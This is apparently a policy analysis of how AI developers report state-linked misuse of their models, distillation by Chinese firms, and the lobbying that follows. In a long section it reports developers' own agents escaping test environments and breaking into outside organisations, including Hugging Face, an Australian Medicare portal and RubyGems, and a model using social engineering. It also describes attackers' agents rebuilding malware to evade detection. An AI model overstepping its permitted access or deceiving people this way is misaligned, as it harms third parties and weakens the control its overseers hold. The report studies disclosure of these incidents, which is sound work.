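In its full report, Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't state its level of confidence or set out the evidence. In a shorter announcement on the same day, Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution. By September 2026, it was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The change may just be loose drafting, but a government considering whether to raise the case with Beijing would need to know which wording Anthropic stood by.

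### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major report, which is much longer, covers hacking, surveillance, fraud and distillation, as well as nine influence operations, six weapons-related projects and five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic picked the cases it found most notable and novel, so they do not show how common such misuse is.

The most serious espionage case is probably GTG-20006. Its operators used Claude to help run attacks on more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and companies that make drone parts, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. They had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malicious software, and rebuild it if they could.

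Anthropic says the operators' methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage, and that its attribution fits public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments have publicly tied to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's attribution therefore rests partly on earlier work by governments and another company. Anthropic does not say how confident it is in this attribution.

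Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its attributions. It has low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants among people with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. It has medium confidence that a different contractor was monitoring dissidents for Chinese government clients. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. The users in that case had written standing instructions for Claude that named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers of the work.

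These distinctions are useful to a government because they separate what Anthropic knows from what it suspects. They would be more useful if Anthropic gave fuller reasons for them. A file that names officials as its readers shows whom its author hoped to reach, but a consultant looking for work might also name them. Anthropic refers to further evidence but does not describe all of it.

Anthropic calls the GTG-10007 operation espionage but does not claim that the Chinese state directed it, so the label can mislead. The operators spoke Chinese, probably lived in the city of Changsha and targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic found that they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for people working for Chinese foreign intelligence. They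 may have had a government client or been building a portfolio to show employers.

Anthropic says that it "shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". The last two words make it hard to tell which cases it reported to any authority. Anthropic did tell government authorities about an Iranian user who was compiling targeting advice against American naval forces, and about the platform that gave researchers hidden access to its models, but it doesn't say which governments it told.

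Another case involved software for suppressing air defences. The user, whom Anthropic linked to a research academy of the Chinese military, changed the software's default scenario to a set of targets in Taiwan. American and Taiwanese defence officials would want to know about this. In its account of the case, Anthropic mentions a ban and better safeguards but doesn't mention notifying any government. The general sentence about notification may cover this case, or Anthropic may not have told any government.

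In the biological cases, Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or specific techniques. It explained that the users were working scientists, that it was not accusing them of intending harm, and that naming them could put them at risk of harm. A government would need those names to act on the information.

### How the companies' reports compare

OpenAI published a report on two groups of Chinese accounts in June 2026. It attributed the accounts to China because, among other things, the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. OpenAI thought one group probably worked for a private technology company whose clients were provincial governments. Users in this group uploaded a document about influencing public opinion and creating accounts that social media companies would not detect.

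OpenAI tied the other group to a wider network of fake accounts on the social media platform X. Those accounts had reposted the group's material, and accounts from both had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. Some of the network's posts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, so OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own reputation. It acknowledged that neither campaign had attracted much genuine attention.

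OpenAI did not mention notifying authorities in that report, but in October 2026 it said it had told the relevant authorities about its Russian and Iranian cases. A year earlier, it had promised more broadly to "share insights with partners" where appropriate, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. "Partners" could include governments or mean only other companies. OpenAI does not seem to have a fixed rule about disclosing its contacts with government, so its silence in June is only weak evidence that it told nobody.

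OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers accounts linked to Rybar, a propaganda network based in Russia. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts "originating in Russia" that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. That phrase refers to where the users were, which doesn't by itself establish a link to the Russian state, because private propagandists also work in Russia.

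Google has more kinds of evidence than Anthropic or OpenAI because it can combine records from Gemini, its AI model, with what its Mandiant division learns while investigating break-ins for clients. In its May 2026 tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group uses established names for several hacking groups, which lets other researchers compare its findings with their own. It often describes a group as having a "nexus" with a state, meaning some kind of link, without claiming that the state directs the group.

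The same report includes long tables of the attackers' techniques but no list of network addresses or file signatures from their operations. In it, Google says it works with law enforcement "when appropriate" but does not link this to a particular case. SecurityBrief US reported that Google disrupted several campaigns covered in its September tracker by disabling accounts and other assets. In the tracker's November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group covered the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

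Microsoft often learns of attacks from the victims' side, because so many organisations use Windows and Microsoft's email services. In July 2026 it described a technique for attacking hotel guests through the wifi. Two months later, Anthropic pointed out that GTG-20006 had used the same technique. Anthropic could also describe how the operators had used AI to carry it out.

| Report | States named | Confidence stated | Indicators published | Authorities mentioned |
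|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | No graded levels | Group names and techniques, but no technical traces | No agency named |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | China | None in the full report | None | "Relevant authorities" |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Mainly China, North Korea and Russia | Mostly "suspected" or "nexus" | Techniques and names of malware, but no list of indicators | Law enforcement, in general terms |
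| OpenAI, June 2026 | China | "Likely" | Screenshots and hashtags, but no technical list | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mainly China, Iran and Russia; also the United Arab Emirates and Mali | Low to high in some cases, none in others | Yes, for many cases | Government authorities in a few cases; elsewhere "where appropriate" |

### Do the reports contain enough evidence?

Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing defences could detect the kind of tools the attackers had used. A researcher who writes as djnn complained in a blog post that Anthropic had accused China without showing how it reached that conclusion. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told the news site Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of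 the models than everyone else.

Part of the complaint is that defenders could not act on the report because it did not list the attackers' addresses. Companies could have searched their old records for those addresses in minutes, but they learned only that such attacks are possible.

The attackers' choice of tools weakens this complaint a little. According to Anthropic, they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. File signatures for those tools would have set off many false alarms. But the attackers also needed servers to run their operation and receive stolen data, and the addresses of those servers could have helped other victims.

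The complaint that nobody could check the report is harder to answer, because Anthropic named none of the targets and outsiders could not ask them what happened. MITRE works largely from published reports, so its catalogue entry is not independent confirmation. Readers have little evidence beyond Anthropic's word that China was responsible or that Claude did most of the work.

Anthropic said in the report that it had shared information with affected organisations and industry partners. If it gave them the technical details, the people who needed them most urgently already had them. But that would not help victims Anthropic had failed to identify. The attackers may also have used other tools or models against targets that never appeared in Anthropic's records.

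Anthropic has since published more, and many cases in the September 2026 report have a section of indicators, including network addresses and website names. For the network of fake news sites, Anthropic printed a sample and offered the full list separately. In a fraud case involving dating apps, it gave some details only to Apple and Google, which could remove the apps from their stores. Anthropic does not say whether the criticism of 2025 prompted any of this, but these disclosures meet much of the demand for information that defenders can use.

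Such lists of indicators may lose some of their value. GTG-20006 had its agents rebuild malicious software whenever a security product recognised it, so a published signature could be out of date within days. An old signature can still help someone search past records for a break-in, and it lets other researchers test Anthropic's account. Developers that stop publishing indicators because attackers change them quickly would also make their own accounts harder to test.

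Reports of influence operations are easier to check than reports of hacking, because the results appear in public. OpenAI published screenshots of X posts containing text from the banned ChatGPT accounts, and anyone who had seen the posts before X suspended the accounts behind them could compare the two. But only OpenAI can link the posts to private prompts, so outsiders have to trust its claim that ChatGPT wrote the text.

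The best support for these reports comes from people who reached similar conclusions with different evidence. In the case of the Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, All Eyes on Wagner had independently identified the people involved. In another case, Anthropic found a surveillance company using Claude in ways that closely matched a brochure from leaked Colombian military files, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, the case in which it made its most striking claims, includes no comparable outside source.

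## What happened when developers' own models were the intruders?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during training or testing. The companies had not intended this. The models were working as agents, able to take many steps without a person approving each one.

One common reason for late reporting, not knowing who the intruder was, does not apply in these cases. The victim of a human hacker may never learn who the hacker was, but a developer whose own model is the intruder has records of what the model did and can identify it without help from the NSA. Someone still has to search those records, and the developer then has to report its own failure.

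### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It had detected the break-in earlier that week and had already reported it to law enforcement.

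OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI did not know this when Hugging Face made its announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August, it published a technical report with most of these dates.

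These details fit what journalists had heard earlier. On 24 July, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) reported claims that the company had missed the attack for days. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert.

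The FBI declined to comment (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), so it is unclear what the bureau did with the information or whether it had begun to suspect OpenAI. It is also unclear whether OpenAI contacted the FBI itself. In describing its initial response, OpenAI mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, but no government agency. It may have had no legal duty to tell one, because state reporting laws arguably did not cover the incident (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

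### Reporting an attacker nobody can identify

In 2023, OpenAI's executives decided whether to call the FBI by asking whether the hacker had ties to a foreign government. Hugging Face could not have used that test, because it knew that its attacker was automated and skilled but not who was running it.

A company that reports only suspected state attacks might have failed to report this one because it had no evidence of a foreign government's involvement. Or it might have taken the attacker's skill as a sign of a state and sent the FBI looking in the wrong country. Hugging Face made a better guess. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI's admission that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

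Companies need a threshold for reporting break-ins, since the FBI cannot investigate every stolen password. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had reached several days before it knew who was responsible. It could have immediately applied a threshold based on how serious the access was, but one based on the attacker's identity would have required information that only OpenAI had.

An early report can also help when the victim has no suspect. OpenAI's agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, so several organisations might each have held part of the evidence, and an agency that heard from all of them could have combined it. There is no public sign that this happened. The two companies solved the case by comparing credentials, and the report to law enforcement may not have helped.

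### Warnings before July

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were getting out of control. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents taking the same kind of test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

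At the time, these looked like internal problems with no outside victim to notify. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's agents had already reached outside the company on 13 May, when one used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. OpenAI included this in its August report, but in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the activity went further. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test them for weaknesses. Two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI then told Hugging Face privately, four months after the activity.

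Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. That is possible but hard to establish, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the later attack. An inquiry in May would at least have shown OpenAI that its agents would use other people's accounts.

Outsiders also found some of the other cases first. Agents linked to OpenAI had interfered with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it.

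OpenAI may have known much more about an incident on a dormant German wiki, which it confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

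This difference affects whether a reporting rule would help. A legal deadline would not have helped with RubyGems if nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. If the employees' account of the wiki is right, OpenAI had the information and chose not to publish it, and a deadline might have forced it to do so.

OpenAI blamed the lack of a clear industry standard for reporting "misalignment", its term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and said it was working with dozens of regulators on the problem, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This is a fair point about what to publish and when, but a weaker excuse for not telling a system's owner about a break-in. Notifying the owner is ordinary practice in computer security, and OpenAI did so in July, when it contacted Hugging Face within about a day of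 the alert.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about a break-in. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

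The fullest timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. An Associated Press story from September dates the break-in to 18 July, probably a mistake for 18 June, which was the date in the United States when it happened.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and testing runs. It did not tell Australia until 2.42 am on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

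The email described a "security vulnerability" and said an OpenAI model had used it to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file on the server. It also offered a briefing. The email included the important facts but read like a bug report from an outside researcher. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours.

The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email. Even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

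Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian government departments and found that "our models took actions we did not intend". The review helps to explain why OpenAI took until August to find the break-in, but not why it took four weeks after recording it to send the email.

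OpenAI may have needed some of those four weeks to check what the agent had touched and whether other departments were affected. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. But the email was short, and OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning while it kept checking. It published its long technical report on Hugging Face during the same period.

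The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the break-in. The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Australia was responsible for a small part of the delay. About 92 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office. The agent's actions went unrecorded for up to 54 of those days, OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the news took the last nine days to get through the Australian government to the prime minister's office. Even that shorter delay shows that a report can reach a government without reaching the officials who need it.

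The harm in this case was minor. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data were "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. The same delay could have done much more harm if the agent had left a way back into the server or taken patients' records.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own models. On 30 July, nine days after that admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered three companies' systems (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in all. It discussed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

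The quick review suggests that a developer can find such break-ins in its records once it looks. Perhaps nobody would have looked without the Hugging Face case. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing incidents that outsiders had not exposed, but it is unclear how soon it told each victim or whether it told any government.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found a further case itself. It reported in the summer that an Anthropic model had used social engineering, which means deceiving people to get something from them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). British officials did not have to wait for a company's report because their own staff were running the test.

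American legislators were in a weaker position. In early August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand more information about their security. Anthropic responded to the wider concern by calling for shared standards on how companies build and secure their testing environments. Such standards might prevent some break-ins, but they would not establish whom a company should notify when one occurs.

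Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed similar incidents in September, which affected three companies according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The timing of any private notices in these cases is unclear.

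At least one American state, Alabama, has also begun an official investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database. The summary may not be fully reliable, since it seems to describe Hugging Face as the main target of Meta's and Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

### How long did each notice take?

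The table counts days from the end of each break-in where the dates are known.

| Break-in | Developer detected it | Developer told the victim | Government learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: probing of Hugging Face, 13 May | Partly by August; the rest in September, through an outside researcher | September, about 4 months | Unclear | Partly in August; the rest in September |
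| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days | 10 September, 83 days | 10 September, through the same email; prime minister's office after about 92 days | 24 September, 97 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, 7 days, after an alert about separate activity on 19 July | 20 July, 7 days | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; any notice from OpenAI unclear | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
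| Anthropic: four incidents, dates unclear | At least three by 30 July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta: one company, date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| Google: three companies, dates unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

OpenAI's quickest notification went to Hugging Face, which had already made the July attack public. Hugging Face was investigating and had involved law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long. Australia had not noticed its break-in, and OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording it to notify the Australians. Two cases are too few to prove that outside pressure explains the difference in speed. The July attack was also far more serious, and OpenAI's staff discovered it while already responding to separate agent activity inside the company's own systems.

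The gaps in the table are mostly in the columns for victims and governments. Developers make their publication dates public, but they seldom say when they privately notified either group. The Medicare dates are available because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister released it.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

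The Commission gained stronger powers under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The Commission may not be able to use those powers here. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped. The companies could support this argument by pointing out that they had not released some of the models involved. The Commission could reply that the agents had broken into real organisations. The reported plan does not extend to Meta or Google, although both have confirmed break-ins of the same kind.

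## Are public reports about China also a form of lobbying?

Developers choose which threats to publicise and whom to tell. Critics say the companies use that choice to win export controls, protection from foreign rivals or rules that suit them. Adversarial distillation is the best test case, because developers have accused named Chinese competitors of it and the US government has responded. The accusations are probably broadly true, and the companies have openly used them to argue for policies they want. It is harder to judge whether the reports are selective, because outsiders can't see what the companies left out.

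Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of the charge in November 2025. Anthropic had just published its account of the GTG-1002 attacks, and a US senator had responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told the senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get rid of open-source models. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Meta had released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so it also had a stake in the argument.

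### False, selective or self-serving?

The charge combines several claims that need different evidence. To show that a report is false, for example, critics would need something like the accused company's own records, an independent examination of the developer's logs, or a retraction.

A true report can still mislead if the developer reported cases selectively. If Anthropic had caught European start-ups distilling Claude on a similar scale but named only Chinese companies, readers would be misled about who does it. Critics could show such selectivity by comparing everything a developer detected with what it published. A developer can also be selective about its audience, for example by telling Congress about a Chinese competitor while telling nobody about its own security failures.

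A developer might also use a true and complete report to argue for a policy. The claim that a developer has done this is the easiest to check, because there is usually public evidence of who received the report, what the company recommended in it, and whether the company already wanted that policy. It is also the least damaging claim, because a report can be accurate even if the company uses it to lobby.

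### OpenAI's memo to a House committee

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A year earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington with R1, a cheap model that rivalled American ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on what American developers had built, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

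OpenAI's most specific claims were about DeepSeek's staff. It reported seeing accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers, which pass requests on to a model and can hide where they came from. OpenAI also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically, according to Reuters text in The News. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

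These two claims need different evidence. OpenAI's logs could show which accounts used a router, and perhaps link them to DeepSeek. They could also show that software sent the requests, but not necessarily who wrote it.

OpenAI also described activity by unauthorised resellers, several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and occasional activity from Russia. It reported that attackers had moved beyond copying answers and were using its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, quoted these parts of the memo in congressional testimony (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*).

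OpenAI seems to have used its memo, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", to make a general case for American AI as well as to report an offence. It wanted the government to share intelligence with developers and work with them on norms and best practices for defence. It also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored topics such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, which has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

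OpenAI had a commercial reason to make that case. It has to recover billions of dollars in spending from paying customers, while DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription for their models.

The choice of recipient also suggests advocacy. The House Select Committee on the CCP can hold hearings, request documents and press government departments to act. In a letter to the Commerce Department, it used records it had requested from Nvidia to describe how the chip company had helped DeepSeek improve R1. But the committee can't search a suspect's computer, trace an account abroad or impose sanctions, and it must leave advancing legislation to other committees.

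The memo was therefore better suited to influencing policy than to starting an investigation. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, responded the same day by saying that "steal, copy, and kill" was the Chinese Communist Party's playbook. Two months later, he co-sponsored a bill to punish distillation. OpenAI also released the memo to the public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

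A company can reasonably want both an investigation and a change in the law, so lobbying through public reports doesn't rule out private reports to agencies that could investigate. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft started looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data improperly, and OpenAI began raising the matter privately.

OpenAI had used the Chinese threat in lobbying before. In March 2025, it told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. In the same submission, it argued that American models needed to remain able to learn from copyrighted material for the country to stay ahead, as Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported. The argument has some logic, because a rival that ignores copyright has more to train on, but OpenAI would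 benefit greatly from a favourable copyright rule even if China had no AI industry.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic published its own accusation 11 days after OpenAI's memo. The more than 16 million exchanges it reported came from three campaigns of very different sizes.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | Main evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
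| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the traffic. DeepSeek, the company that most worried Washington, was responsible for about 1 per cent.

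Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. But tracing an account to a company's researchers does not by itself show distillation, because researchers also use chatbots for ordinary work. Anthropic's evidence of distillation is the pattern of requests. Hundreds of coordinated accounts might send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's users also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed. Such text is valuable for training a model, and few ordinary customers would want it in bulk.

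The totals are less certain than the existence of the campaigns. Chinese users can't buy Claude directly, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic does not explain in detail how it separated the two, so its count may include some ordinary traffic.

Anthropic openly drew a policy conclusion from its findings. It wrote that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", because a company needs advanced chips both to train models directly and to distil at scale. Anthropic had supported those controls for years.

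The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, that chip controls achieve less than their supporters hoped, if a company short of chips can close part of the gap by collecting Claude's answers through a reseller. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that distillation weakens the argument for the controls, though it supports sanctioning the Chinese companies. Anthropic is right that training on the answers takes computing power, but it does not estimate how much. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether tighter chip controls would do much to limit distillation.

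The timing was convenient for Anthropic. In January 2026 the Trump administration had relaxed its review of some chip exports to China, and supporters of the controls needed new arguments. Anthropic may simply have published when it finished investigating, since it caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. But Anthropic gave no dates for any of the campaigns, so readers can't tell how long it held the findings before publishing.

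### The White House and the State Department

The government responded ten weeks after OpenAI's memo. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Asia Times, the entities had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, as well as jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

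Kratsios conceded that a distilled model does not fully match the original, but was concerned that it could look comparable on selected benchmarks at a much lower price. He also warned that foreign developers could remove security measures and mechanisms meant to keep a model truthful and politically neutral, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

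In NSTM-4, Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. OpenAI had asked for two of these measures, intelligence sharing and best practices, in February. The memorandum imposed no penalties. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described it as the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints.

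The companies clearly influenced the policy, but they may not have been its only cause. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed a centre for sharing threat information, partly to counter distillation. But OpenAI had been raising the issue privately before then, so it is unclear where the idea came from.

The State Department's warning to other governments on 24 April covered the same three companies that Anthropic had named. Officials could have reached that list by themselves, but OpenAI had also complained about several other Chinese developers and university laboratories, so Anthropic's report probably at least helped to shape the department's message.

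### Sanctions in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April, with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. Huizenga called distillation "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" (Michigan Public, 2026). As introduced, the bill would protect only "closed-source" models with American owners, so a company that publishes its models' weights would get no protection for those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would benefit most.

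The bill broadly defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The methods it covers include getting round access controls, using false credentials, and breaking terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests. The definition of an attacker is also broad, covering any foreign company that attempts this, even one based in a country friendly to the United States.

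The State Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify the attackers and the resellers that helped them. A committee of officials from several departments would then vote on adding attackers identified after that first assessment to the Entity List, along with affiliates in which they share at least 50 per cent ownership. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could also freeze the attackers' property in the United States and ban transactions with them. The bill would permit these sanctions but not require them, which Just Security calls an advantage because the president could withhold them in return for better behaviour.

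The weak point of the State Department's public list of attackers is the evidence, because the list could not reveal a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. A Chinese company might therefore be listed without seeing the evidence against it. According to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, critics worry that officials could rely too heavily on AI companies' disclosures, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

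The critics also object that private contracts would help define an offence under federal sanctions. Terms of service differ between companies, and a company can change its own at any time. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would protect open-source development and safety research. Congress could adopt this narrower definition and still cover the cases that prompted the bill, including the conduct that Anthropic described.

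An accusation can have serious effects without being especially well proved. Officials can already put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy. According to a Just Security article, this is a fairly low threshold that the existing record appears to meet. Much of that record comes from the American companies that compete with the accused.

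Sanctions that freeze assets would probably also win those companies some customers. Some American firms have built products on Chinese models whose weights are free to download. Airbnb uses such models for customer support, according to FDD. If sanctions made this legally risky, some users would presumably switch to paid American models.

Still, the bill goes beyond the help with defence that OpenAI reportedly requested in February. Industry groups have also complained that it would burden cloud providers by making them screen customers more carefully. Members of Congress had their own reasons to be tough on China, so the developers could get a tougher bill than they had asked for without writing it.

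The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It then needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Hansen was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Congress could instead attach it to the annual defence bill. If Congress does neither before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

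In October a bipartisan group proposed a milder measure that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks. One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

### Do the companies apply a double standard?

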